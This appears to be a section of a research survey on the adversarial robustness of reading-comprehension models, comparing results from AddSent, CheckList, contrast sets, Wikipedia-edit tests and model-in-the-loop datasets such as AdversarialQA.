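### Whether an attack on one model works on another

For each attack, Jia and Liang took the text selected to defeat one model and tested the other models on it. The table shows F1 for the two single models.

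| Model the attack targeted | Model tested | AddSent | AddAny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM | Match-LSTM | 27.3 | 7.6 |
| Match-LSTM | BiDAF | 40.3 | 57.1 |
| BiDAF | BiDAF | 34.3 | 4.8 |
| BiDAF | Match-LSTM | 32.7 | 58.4 |

AddSent's sentences transferred well between models. The sentences that were worst for Match-LSTM lowered BiDAF's score to 40.3, compared with 45.7 for sentences picked at random. A sentence that misleads one model is therefore more likely to mislead another, as you would expect if both had learned similar shortcuts from the same training data.

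AddAny's word sequences lost most of their effect on models other than the one they were tuned against. Those that brought Match-LSTM down to 7.6 left BiDAF at 57.1, so the search had mainly found peculiarities of one trained model. The sequences transferred better between closely related models, since those aimed at the BiDAF ensemble lowered the single BiDAF to 25.0. The average of 6.7 is thus evidence of how badly a model can fail against an opponent who can query it thousands of times, but much weaker evidence of how the model will respond to text that nobody has tuned against it.

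Transformers were even harder to fool with nonsense text generated against other models. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, tested them on the AddAny and AddCommon text that Jia and Liang had produced for older models. On the most damaging AddAny set, RoBERTa's EM fell from 85.8 to 77.3, while Match-LSTM's fell from 60.8 to 35.7. AddCommon lowered the scores of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet by about two points or less. Aspillaga and colleagues did not run the search against the transformers themselves, which would probably have lowered the scores further.

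### Objections to the added sentences

AddSent's sentences are often strange. One mentions a television division of Central Park, and another, quoted by Jia and Liang, describes an Alaskan archipelago made up almost entirely of hamsters. No encyclopedia would contain such sentences, so you can't use a low AddSent score to estimate how often a model will fail on real articles.

Models should still be able to handle these strange sentences. The people in the experiment hadn't practised on them either, and an absurd claim about hamsters should be easier to dismiss than a sensible one. In 100 sentences that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble, Jia and Liang also found only seven minor grammar errors and one sentence that could count as answering the question, because AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

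Another objection is that training on SQuAD 1.1 did little to teach models to check whether a sentence actually answers the question. This is a fair explanation of the failures, though it doesn't make them less real, and SQuAD 2.0 was partly a response to the problem.

The test also puts the added sentence last every time and uses the same fake answer for every answer of a given type, such as "Chicago" for a place or "Jeff Dean" for a person. A low score might therefore be due to the sentence's position or to those particular words.

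Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tested this using a version of BiDAF with an extra attention layer and ELMo word vectors. This design was the third-best single model on the SQuAD leaderboard in January 2018. They trained it on ordinary SQuAD data and tested it against several variations of the attack, always scoring it on the version of each passage where it did worst.

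| Added sentence | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 84.7 |
| At the end | 42.5 |
| At the beginning | 41.5 |
| In a random place | 40.5 |
| At the beginning, with different fake answers | 42.0 |

The scores differ by only two points, so neither the position nor the choice of fake answers explains the failure. Jia and Liang had earlier found a similar result. A BiDAF model they trained on the original data scored 34.8 on AddSent and 34.3 on AddSentMod, a variant that puts the added sentence at the beginning and uses new fake answers. The position does matter once a model has trained on AddSent's sentences, because the model can then learn to ignore sentences in that position.

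### Later models on the same test

Later models did much better without any training on added sentences. The table combines F1 scores from Jia and Liang, *QAInfomax* (Yeh and Chen, 2019), and *InfoBERT* (2020). The last two papers propose ways to make models more robust, but the table shows the scores of the unmodified models.

| | Original passages | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (2016) | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 |
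| FusionNet ensemble (2017) | 83.6 | 51.4 | 60.7 |
| QANet (2018) | 83.8 | 45.2 | 55.7 |
| BERT-base (2018) | 88.5 | 51.0 | 63.4 |
| RoBERTa-large (2019) | 93.5 | 72.9 | 80.6 |
| People (2017) | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

Higher scores on the original SQuAD passages didn't always carry over to the adversarial ones. BERT-base scored almost five points higher than the FusionNet ensemble on the original passages but no higher under AddSent. RoBERTa-large slightly exceeded the human score on the original passages but fell 8.6 points below it under AddOneSent.

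Other published scores are much higher. *Models in the Loop* (2021) reports 82.4 on AddSent and 86.9 on AddOneSent for the same RoBERTa-large, also trained only on SQuAD and scoring the same 93.5 F1 on the original passages, and 85.0 and 89.0 for ELECTRA-large. At face value, these scores put ELECTRA-large more than five points above people on AddSent and level with them on AddOneSent.

The difference probably comes from how the scores are averaged. Hugging Face's *squad adversarial* lists 3,560 question-answer pairs in the public AddSent file and 1,787 in the AddOneSent file. Jia and Liang used 1,000 questions, and AddOneSent adds at most one sentence to each passage. The AddOneSent file therefore seems to contain the 1,000 original passages and 787 altered ones, which would leave 2,560 altered passages in the AddSent file. Averaging over every row counts many unaltered passages and doesn't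 select the version of each passage on which the model does worst.

This account can be checked against RoBERTa-large's scores. In *InfoBERT*, its average of 80.6 on AddOneSent would cover 787 altered passages and 213 unaltered ones. If it scored 93.5 on the unaltered ones, it must have scored about 77.1 on the rest. A plain average over the rows of the two files would then be

$$\frac{1000 \times 93.5 + 2560 \times 77.1}{3560} \approx 81.7, \qquad \frac{1000 \times 93.5 + 787 \times 77.1}{1787} \approx 86.3$$

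These figures are within a point of the 82.4 and 86.9 in *Models in the Loop*. By the same reasoning in reverse, ELECTRA-large would score about 82 on the altered passages and about 85 on AddOneSent under Jia and Liang's scoring, the latter roughly four points below people. Two AddSent scores are comparable only if both use the worst version of each passage, and papers don't always specify this.

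Aspillaga and colleagues did take the worst version, but they reported exact match (EM). On AddSent, BERT fell from 82.5 to 55.9, XLNet from 85.2 to 61.6, and RoBERTa from 85.8 to 61.5. They found it encouraging that the models with the best ordinary scores were also the most robust, and concluded that reading ability was improving in a balanced way.

A much larger comparison only partly supports that conclusion. Miller and colleagues ran AddSent on more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard. On average, models scored 1.51 F1 points higher on AddSent for each additional point on SQuAD. But a linear fit explained only 73% of the variation in AddSent scores, compared with at least 89% on the study's test sets of ordinary text, so two models with the same SQuAD score could differ considerably on AddSent.

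The slope of 1.51 also overstates how quickly the models caught up. A model that already scores 90 on SQuAD has much less room to improve there than on AddSent. When Miller and colleagues converted both scores to a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 100, the slope was 0.99. On that scale the models improved at about the same rate on both tests, and the gap between the two scores stayed roughly constant.

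Small transformers still fail often. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, trained two sizes of ELECTRA on SQuAD 1.1. EM fell from 78.2 on SQuAD to 54.0 on AddSent for the small model (14 million parameters), and from 85.5 to 68.9 for the base model (110 million). Their breakdown by question complexity covers 3,560 examples, so these scores are probably also averages over rows, and would be lower if each question were scored on its worst version.

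Their error analysis is harder to use. It lists 2,089 errors by the small model among the 3,560 examples, which would mean an EM of 41.3, not 54.0. It attributes only 20.7% of the errors to distractors, far below Jia and Liang's 96.6%, but it includes errors the model would have made without any attack. It also attributes 40.4% to negation, although AddSent's rules swap antonyms, names and numbers rather than inserting words such as "not".

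Models that write their own answers are also still vulnerable, despite their size. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) finds that distractors in the supplied text easily mislead language models.

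## Small edits to the passage or the question

Unlike AddSent, many robustness tests edit existing text in the passage or question, such as a name, a letter or a punctuation mark. What counts as a failure depends on whether the edit should change the answer.

A model is oversensitive if it changes its answer after an edit that keeps the meaning the same. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a model that correctly answered "How long is the Rhine?" with "1,230 km", but answered "more than 1,050,000" when the question ended with two question marks.

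Other edits change the correct answer or make the question unanswerable. A model that still gives its old answer is overstable. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) call this fault "undersensitivity" in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*. In one of their passages, the Spanish attack Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. A BERT model was asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the attack, and it answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When "Fort Caroline" in the question was replaced with "Robert Oppenheimer", the model gave the same answer with 99% probability.

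A model that ignores most of the question can do well on tests that add typing errors, because the errors would rarely affect its answer. Changing Fort Caroline to Oppenheimer would rarely affect its answer either, and tests that make this kind of change detect the fault.

### Rewordings and typing errors

Ribeiro and colleagues automatically generated paraphrases by translating questions into French or Portuguese and back, and kept those that changed the model's answer. They turned the wording changes into search-and-replace rules and dropped any rule that seemed to preserve the meaning less than 90% of the time. The table shows four rules for a version of BiDAF, with the share of its correct answers that each rule made wrong.

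| Rule | Example | Change in the answer | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is" becomes "What's" (also "has" and similar verbs) | "What's the NASUWT?" | "Trade unions" to "Teachers in Wales" | 2% |
| "What" becomes "So what" before a verb | "So what was Ghandi's work called?" | "Satyagraha" to "Civil Disobedience" | 2% |
| "What" becomes "And what" before a past-tense verb | "And what did Tesla develop in 1887?" | "an induction motor" to "laboratory" | 2% |
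| "What" becomes "Which" before a noun | "Which resource was mined in the Newcastle area?" | "coal" to "wool" | 1% |

Adding a second question mark to a question made the model get 3% of its previously correct answers wrong. Edits like this each cause a small loss, but people make them all the time without thinking.

It is harder to be sure that an automatic rewording keeps the meaning. When Ribeiro and colleagues asked experts to check their rules for two other tasks, the experts accepted an average of 17.3 out of 20 rules for film reviews, but only 8.7 out of 20 for questions about images. The rules in the table look harmless, but some of the answers counted as wrong may be right. When one rule was applied to a question asking what else the oncorhynchus is called, the model's answer changed from "chum salmon" to "keta", another name for the same fish.

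*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that borrows from software testing. The tester goes through a list of abilities, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three types of test for each. Invariance tests use edits that should not affect the output, directional tests use edits that should change the output in a known way, and minimum functionality tests use short, simple examples with known answers.

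In an invariance test of a BERT-large model that scored 93.2 F1 on SQuAD, swapping two neighbouring letters in the question changed the model's answer 11.6% of the time. For a passage about Newcomen steam engines, changing "duty" to "udty" in the question changed the answer from "7 million" to "5 million". The 11.6% rate isn't comparable with the losses in the table, because an invariance test counts every changed answer, including a change from one wrong answer to another. Testers can therefore use questions without labelled answers.

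### Renamed people and places

Changing a name also preserves the answer if the new name replaces the old one everywhere. If every "Tesla" in a passage and its question became "Novak", the passage would still give Prague as the city Novak moved to in 1880. But a model that relied on what it had learned about Tesla in pretraining, rather than on the passage, might no longer find the answer.

*On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2021) describes how renaming entities affects three pretrained model designs on five datasets. The replacements included names from the same test set, common names and arbitrary strings. Models consistently did worse after the renaming, especially on datasets built by distant supervision, like TriviaQA. This is probably because the text around the marked answer in such datasets often doesn't support it, so models gain more from remembering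 which names go together.

SpanBERT, a variant of BERT pretrained with whole runs of words hidden, was more robust than RoBERTa, although the two had similar accuracy on the original names.

Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, replaced the names of people, countries, cities, other locations, nationalities and organisations in SQuAD 2.0 with African ones. The three models they tested had the most difficulty with names of people, and large models handled the replacements better than base-sized ones.

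### Contrast sets

To test for overstability, researchers need edits that change the correct answer, and these are difficult to automate because a program would have to work out the new answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that the people who created a dataset make the edits by hand. A contrast set is a group of examples that differ slightly from one original test example and usually have different answers. For $N$ such sets, a model's consistency is

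$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\prod_{(x,y)\in C_i}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

where $C_i$ contains the original example and its edited versions, and the indicator is 1 if the model's answer $f(x)$ is the correct answer $y$. A set therefore counts only if the model gets every example in it right.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, not including SQuAD. Four of the ten involve answering questions about a passage: DROP and Quoref (scored by F1), ROPES (exact match) and BoolQ (accuracy).

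| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | Consistency | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (arithmetic and order of events) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | – | – |
| Quoref (who or what a phrase refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a described effect to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | – | – |

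The most striking consistency figure is for ROPES, where each set has one original and one edited example. If right answers to the two were independent, the model would get both right about $0.477 \times 0.325$, or 15.5%, of the time. The actual figure was only slightly higher, so when the model answered an original question correctly, it was hardly more likely than usual to get the edited version right.

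The edits to DROP targeted known patterns in the data. Questions about which event came first tend to mention events in the order of the paragraph, so the researchers changed that order or swapped the dates. The model scored 47.3 F1 on these examples, compared with 67.5 on questions edited only to add reasoning steps.

The people in the table were members of the research team who had not written the examples they answered. They lost 6.8 points on Quoref, nearly half as much as the model, so some of its edited questions were probably harder or less clear. On ROPES, they lost 3.0 points and the model lost 15.2.

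Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing process, because examples chosen to defeat one model may reflect its peculiarities. The drops in performance therefore don't come from selecting examples that models failed, although the editors did know which patterns earlier models had exploited. Gardner and colleagues also point out that contrast sets can reveal a fault but cannot rule one out, since a model that passes may still fail on an edit nobody thought of.

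### Questions that change while the answer stays

Welbl and colleagues did search for failures. Their program replaced a name in the question with another of the same type, such as one country with another, or a word with another of the same part of speech. If $\hat y$ is the model's answer to the original question $x$, an altered question $x'$ counted as a successful attack when

$$P(\hat y \mid x') > P(\hat y \mid x)$$

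This condition is stricter than it needs to be, since repeating the old answer with less confidence is also a mistake. Questions on which the model had originally abstained were left out.

A BERT-large model trained on SQuAD 2.0 was vulnerable on 54.7% of the questions when the program swapped names, and on up to 95% when it swapped other words. In the largest search for names, the program could make six swaps in a row, trying 256 replacements at each step for each of the five best candidates, which allows up to 7,680 model runs per question. But a single swap with 32 candidate names was enough to expose the vulnerability on 34% of the questions.

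Some altered questions were nonsense or still had the same answer. Welbl and colleagues examined 100 successful attacks of each kind by hand.

| | Names swapped | Other words swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 84% | 51% |
| Ungrammatical | 6% | 10% |
| Makes no sense, such as "Who built the monks?" | 5% | 24% |
| Same answer as before | 5% | 15% |

Counting only the valid share reduces the failure rates to about 46% for names and 48% for other words. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because questions with an invalid attack often had other successful attacks.

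Training on unanswerable questions helped to some extent. With 32 candidate names and one swap, the attack succeeded on 70% of questions for a model trained on SQuAD 1.1, twice the rate for one trained on SQuAD 2.0. But the SQuAD 1.1 model never learned to abstain, so it isn't clear what it should do when a swap makes a question unanswerable.

RoBERTa was vulnerable on 34.5% of the questions, and BERT was also vulnerable on 90.7% of those. But only 17.5% of the altered questions that worked on RoBERTa also worked on BERT, so the wording that exposed the problem was often specific to one model.

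### "Almost" and "not"

A single word in the passage can also change the answer. *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020) tests this with football reports generated from templates. In one report, Naomi Daniel "curled in" a goal from 26 metres and Amanda Collins then scored from 23 metres. The answer to "Who scored the farthest goal?" is Daniel. If Daniel "almost curled in" or "didn't succeed in curling in" the goal, the answer is Collins.

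A model trained on Wikipedia paragraphs might fail simply because it has never had to compare distances in a football report. Each of the 4,200 test items therefore has three versions: the original, one with the inserted words, and a control without the sentence about Daniel's goal. The answer to the control is also Amanda Collins. If $B^+$, $I^+$ and $C^+$ are the sets of items a model gets right in the original, edited and control versions, its score is

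$$\text{DICE} = \frac{|B^+\cap I^+\cap C^+|}{|B^+\cap C^+|}$$

The formula leaves out items that the model gets wrong even without the inserted words. If a model gets both the original and the control right on 1,000 items and the edited version right on 160 of those, it scores 16%.

That was the score of RoBERTa-large trained on SQuAD, which had 93.3 F1 on the SQuAD development set. BiDAF, with 76.9 F1, scored 12%. The largest version of ALBERT, another BERT-like model, had 94.4 F1 and scored 29%, so it beat RoBERTa-large by about one F1 point but by much more on these words. No model in the study scored above 40%, whichever dataset it was trained on. People answered 87% of 100 edited examples correctly.

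Most of the models' mistakes were consistent with overstability. When a model got the original and the control right but the edited version wrong, it repeated the original answer 82% of the time.

Schlegel and colleagues also looked for the reason in the training data. Expressions like "almost" are not especially rare, and 5% of SQuAD's training passages contain one from the group that models found hardest. But when they examined 647 questions from four datasets where such an expression was close to the answer, only one had an answer that depended on it, so training did little to teach models how these words affect an answer.

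The SQuAD-trained BERT-large model also failed many of CheckList's minimum functionality tests.

| Passage | Question | Wrong answer | Failure rate on such examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is." | "Who is a writer?" | Aaron | 67.5% |
| "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." | "Who is not an actor?" | Mark | 100% |
| "Logan became a farmer before Danielle did." | "Who became a farmer last?" | Logan | 82.9% |
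| "Richard bothers Elizabeth." | "Who is bothered?" | Richard | 60.8% |

Picking one of the two names at random would fail about half the time, so a 100% failure rate means the model was following a rule that gives the wrong answer. In the second example, the rule could be to choose the name closest to "actor".

Word matching explains only part of the failure. On sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is", the model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time, but its error rate was only 3.2% when the man and the woman were swapped. Ignoring "not" would have produced high error rates in both cases, so the model's learned association between men and doctors must also have played a part. These passages are also far shorter than SQuAD paragraphs, and CheckList has no control version to measure the effect of length.

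### Real edits from Wikipedia

Most of these tests use edits that a program or a researcher invented. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro took theirs from Wikipedia's revision history. They compared consecutive versions of articles to find where an editor had changed a paragraph that matches a passage in a dataset's development set. They replaced the passage with the edited paragraph and left the question and reference answers unchanged. They kept a question only if its reference answers, or the plausible wrong answers for an unanswerable question, still appeared in the new text.

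The study covers nine datasets and 42 models. Sixteen of the models are encoders such as BERT that were fine-tuned to predict spans, four are versions of Flan-T5, and 22 are chat-style language models, none newer than late 2024.

Real edits lowered the encoders' F1 only slightly on average, by 0.2% to 1.0% of its original value on SQuAD 1.1 and by 0.4% to 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0. The largest loss was 3.06%, for one version of ALBERT on the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0.

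Wu and colleagues then compared 384 cases in which an edit made at least one encoder go from right to wrong with 384 in which every encoder stayed right. The type of edit made little difference. Rephrasing and corrections of grammar or spelling were common in both groups, and even vandalism sometimes led a model to the correct answer. The size of the edit hardly mattered either, but its location did. Among the answerable questions, editors had left the answer sentence untouched in 71.5% of the cases where every encoder stayed right, but in only 34.5% of the failures.

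This fits the earlier evidence that models select answers close to words from the question, since editing the answer sentence can remove those words or add a competing phrase. But in about a third of the failures the answer sentence was unchanged, so edits elsewhere in the passage must have affected the model.

People could usually still answer the questions after the edits. Two annotators tried 210 of the examples that had caused failures, with a third settling disagreements, and found the expected answer in 86% of them. In the other 14%, the edit may have removed or obscured the answer, so those failures may not reflect a weakness in the models.

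To find out whether newer models have the same weaknesses, Wu and colleagues built two harder test sets from the encoders' failures. For each pair of paragraph versions, they chose whichever order produced more failures, so the "edited" paragraph may be the older one. They then dropped every question on which no encoder had failed, leaving 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1 and 442 from SQuAD 2.0.

All the Flan-T5 and chat models did worse on the edited passages in these sets. GPT-4o's inclusion match score on the SQuAD 1.1 set fell from 93.2% to 85.9%, a net loss of 17 questions. One question asks which Goldman Sachs chief executive attended the University of Chicago, and the answer is Jon Corzine. A Wikipedia editor had added more graduates to the list, including Jon Winkelreid, a former chief operating officer of the bank, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 switched their answers to Winkelreid. The editor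 had unintentionally created a distractor much like those of AddSent.

But the losses on these sets are much larger than those on all the edited passages. The table gives the change relative to each model's original score, using F1 for the first two models and inclusion match for the others.

| Model | All edits, SQuAD 1.1 | Selected edits, SQuAD 1.1 | All edits, SQuAD 2.0 | Selected edits, SQuAD 2.0 |
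|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large (encoder) | −0.5% | −15.2% | −1.1% | −15.8% |
| Flan-T5-xl | −1.0% | −11.1% | −1.4% | −12.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.9% | −8.6% | −0.9% | −7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.4% | −15.6% | +0.4% | −9.6% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.4% | −13.2% | −1.3% | −6.6% |

Questions were chosen for the selected sets partly because DeBERTa failed on them, so its large losses there are partly a result of the selection. The other four models were not used in the selection, so their losses are good evidence that different kinds of model share weaknesses. The selected scores don't measure how often an ordinary edit causes an error, because the selection discards most of the harmless edits and those that help. Based on the columns for all edits, which are a better guide, the net effect on SQuAD appears to be around 1%.

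The effect was larger on the other seven datasets, where Wu and colleagues tested 13 chat models without selecting for failures. The average loss was 3.9% on BoolQ, 4.7% on HotpotQA, 8.6% on the English part of TyDi QA, 11% to 13% on the three parts of AdversarialQA, and 22.2% on DROP.

The figure for DROP may be unreliable. Many DROP answers come from calculations, so an editor who corrects a number can change the answer. If the old answer still appears somewhere in the paragraph, the question stays in the test with the wrong answer marked as correct. The annotators checked only examples from SQuAD 2.0, so nobody knows how often this happened. Losses on DROP also ranged from 7.8% for one small Llama model to 43.2% for an even smaller one of the same generation.

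## Training on adversarial examples and removing known biases

In 2017, Jia and Liang tried to make a model robust to misleading sentences by adding some to its training data. The retrained model resisted the original attack but was almost as easy to fool as before with a slightly different one. Later researchers collected more varied questions or changed the training method to discourage models from learning a known shortcut.

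### What BiDAF learned from AddSent's sentences

Having crowdworkers correct a misleading sentence for every SQuAD training example would have cost too much, so Jia and Liang used the uncorrected sentences that AddSent's program generated. They trained one BiDAF model from scratch on both the original and altered examples, and another on the original examples alone. The table gives F1 scores.

| Test | Trained on original examples | Trained on original and altered examples |
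|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The AddSent score doubled with almost no loss on ordinary passages. AddSentMod tests whether the model had learned to reject sentences that don't answer the question. It moves the misleading sentence to the beginning and uses different fake answers (such as "Charles Babbage" for a person). The gain was 35.6 points on AddSent but only 4.9 on AddSentMod, although neither change should matter to a reader who checks what the sentence says.

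Jia and Liang concluded that the model had probably just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject AddSent's usual fake answers. It can't have ignored the last sentence every time, because some ordinary passages have the answer there and its score on those barely fell. It may have combined the two cues. AddSentMod changes both cues at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Wang and Bansal point out that this training never penalises a model for using either cue. Their version, AddSentDiverse, generates more varied examples to remove both. To handle AddSent's antonyms, the model also needed extra inputs marking how words are related in meaning, and these helped only in combination with the varied examples.

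### A score of almost 90% on AddSent

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) report a far better result from training ELECTRA-base on about 80% ordinary SQuAD examples and 20% AddSent examples. EM rose from 68.9 to 88.4 on AddSent and from 85.5 to 90.0 on SQuAD.

They then added a second loss term aimed at wrong names and dates. Software finds up to five other names, dates or numbers in the passage that have the same type as the answer. If $S_c$ is the model's score for the correct span and $S_1, \ldots, S_N$ are its scores for the others, the extra term is

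$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \frac{e^{S_c}}{e^{S_c} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{S_i}}$$

This term is small only when the correct answer scores clearly higher than the other candidates. With it, EM reached 89.9 on AddSent and 90.7 on SQuAD, nearly closing the gap between the two.

The AddSent figure is hard to interpret because the training and test examples probably share passages. The study trained on 1,779 AddSent examples, about half of the 3,560 in the public file. The test set was probably the other half, since all 14 AddSent scores reported after adversarial training match whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,780 (1,600 for the best model). But the file can have several rows for the same question that differ only in the added sentence, and the study doesn't mention splitting the data by passage. If the rows were divided at random, a test row from a question with four rows would have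 at least one of the other three in the training half with probability $1 - (1/2)^3$, or 87.5%.

The ordinary examples raise a similar doubt. The study reports 10,570 of them in one place, the exact size of the SQuAD 1.1 development set, but elsewhere gives that figure for the whole mix. AddSent's questions come from the development set. If the ordinary examples did too, the model had trained on the correct answer to every AddSent question, and its SQuAD score would be inflated as well. However, ELECTRA-small's EM on SQuAD fell from 78.2 to 62.9 after training on the same kind of mix, which doesn't fit this explanation.

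Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh tested only the AddSent attack and left AddOneSent, AdversarialQA and SQuAD 2.0 to future work. They added 715 training examples with four other kinds of misleading sentence, but this lowered ELECTRA-base's AddSent score from 88.4 to 86.1, and they did not test the model on those other kinds. The 89.9 is therefore comparable to BiDAF's 70.4, and they report no score comparable to BiDAF's 39.2. It shows that a larger model can learn to resist AddSent's sentences, at least in passages it may already have seen.

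### Adversarial training without new text

In much of machine learning, "adversarial training" means finding the tiny change to the input numbers that would raise the loss most, making that change and training on the result. For text, these numbers are word vectors, so the method doesn't need new sentences. FreeLB and RXF are methods of this general kind.

*Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) found that adversarial training improved ordinary performance but concluded that the method was not designed to defend against examples like AddSent's. That makes sense because the method trains models against oversensitivity, whereas AddSent exploits overstability.

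Adversarial training may still help somewhat. In *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021), it raised RoBERTa-base's F1 on AddSent and AddOneSent by about 5%. A variant that treats the passage and the question differently added about 1% more.

### Questions written until the model fails

People can devise more kinds of difficulty than AddSent's rules produce. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) built the AdversarialQA dataset by having crowdworkers try to write questions that a live model would answer incorrectly, an approach known as model-in-the-loop collection.

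A worker reads a SQuAD passage, types a question and highlights the answer. The model then answers the same question. The question enters the dataset only if the model's answer has an F1 of 40% or less against the worker's. Otherwise, the worker tries again. The threshold allows for harmless differences, since "New York City" scores 80% against "New York".

Bartolo and colleagues had workers write questions to beat BiDAF, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, all trained on SQuAD 1.1, and collected 12,000 questions against each model. Workers earned $2 for a set of up to five questions. They beat BiDAF on 59.4% of attempts, BERT on 47.1% and RoBERTa on 44.0%. A set took about nine minutes against BiDAF and eleven or twelve against the other two.

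A model can also fail on a question because the question is unclear or its reference answer is wrong. To limit this, the researchers had three other people answer every development and test question, and dropped any question for which none of them matched the writer's answer. They did not apply this filter to the training questions. Between 82.6% and 88.0% of the questions passed, with the lowest share for those written against RoBERTa.

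The questions written against the models match the wording of their passages less closely than SQuAD's do, as would be expected if the models relied on matching words. In samples of 100 questions, the passage stated the answer in almost the same words as the question for 57% of SQuAD questions but only 8% of those written against BiDAF. The longest run of words that a question shares with its passage averages 3.0 in SQuAD and 2.0 in the questions written against RoBERTa.

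Bartolo and colleagues trained models on 10,000 questions of one kind at a time to see what they can learn from such questions. The table shows RoBERTa's F1 on each test set, with human scores for comparison. The SQuAD test set here is half of the development set, with one reference answer per question, so scores are lower than usual.

| Training questions | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa | Natural Questions |
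|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 62.8 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 66.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 61.6 |
| People | – | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 | – |

After training on questions written against the weak BiDAF model, RoBERTa scored 39.9 on the hardest test, almost as high as the 41.0 it scored after training on questions of the same kind as the test. Training on the BiDAF questions lowered its SQuAD score by only 2.8 points. Questions written against stronger models lowered it more, probably because they are less like ordinary questions.

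SQuAD scores no longer fell when the researchers added the adversarial questions to SQuAD's training set instead of replacing it. With all three kinds added, RoBERTa scored 86.9 on SQuAD, 74.1 on the questions written against BiDAF, and 52.7 on those written against RoBERTa. The first adversarial score is close to human performance, but the second is still 21 points below it. BiDAF learned little from the new questions. After training on those written against it, it scored only 11.6 on others of the same kind and 20.9 on SQuAD, compared with 54.3 on SQuAD after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions.

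Low scores on these tests partly reflect how the questions were chosen. The RoBERTa model that the workers faced scored 5.9 on its own test set. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained it on the same data with a different random initialization, it scored 26.7. About 21 points of the apparent difficulty were therefore specific to one trained copy of the model.

### A randomised comparison with ordinary questions

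Bartolo and colleagues compared their questions with SQuAD's, which other workers had written years earlier for different pay. Any advantage could have come from those differences rather than from having a model in the loop. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues ran a randomised study to control for such differences in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021).

One study randomly assigned workers to write questions that would fool BERT-large, questions that would fool ELECTRA-large, or ordinary questions with no model present. All three groups saw the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions per passage. Workers earned 75 cents per passage plus 15 cents for every question that fooled the model, so they could double their base pay by fooling it with all five. The study cost about $50,000 and produced over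 150,000 questions.

For each passage, the researchers counted how many of the five adversarial questions had fooled the model. They then built three datasets with that same number of questions per passage:

- the questions that fooled the model
- a random selection from all the questions written to fool it, successful or not
- a random selection of the ordinary questions

The second dataset separates the effect of trying to fool a model from that of keeping only the questions that do. The table below shows RoBERTa's average F1 on the three AdversarialQA test sets and on 12 datasets from the 2019 MRQA shared task, a competition on generalisation in reading comprehension. The new questions come from the BERT part of the study. In the lower rows, RoBERTa was also trained on 23,100 existing examples from Natural Questions.

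| Training questions | AdversarialQA | MRQA datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 57.5 |
| Written to fool BERT | 46.2 | 55.6 |
| Fooled BERT | 45.5 | 51.0 |
| Existing examples only | 37.5 | 59.1 |
| Existing and ordinary | 42.2 | 61.4 |
| Existing and written to fool BERT | 49.7 | 60.3 |
| Existing and fooled BERT | 50.0 | 55.8 |

Training on adversarial questions improved performance on adversarial tests but reduced it on most other tests. RoBERTa did better on 11 of the 12 MRQA datasets after training on ordinary questions than after training on questions that BERT had answered incorrectly. The exception was DROP, which was also collected with a model in the loop. The pattern was less consistent for ELECTRA, where some of the gains on AdversarialQA disappeared once the existing examples were included.

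Most of the damage came from discarding the questions that failed to fool the model. Keeping them raised RoBERTa's average on the MRQA datasets from 51.0 to 55.6, close to the 57.5 for ordinary questions, and didn't lower its score on AdversarialQA. Kaushik and colleagues likewise concluded that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding.

Their analysis of the questions suggests a reason. In development sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of those written to fool BERT and 50 of those that succeeded in fooling it. The corresponding counts for "who" were 220, 182 and 159. BERT was probably good at dates and names, so workers asked about them less often. A model trained only on the questions that fooled BERT therefore has fewer examples of some of the most common question types in ordinary datasets.

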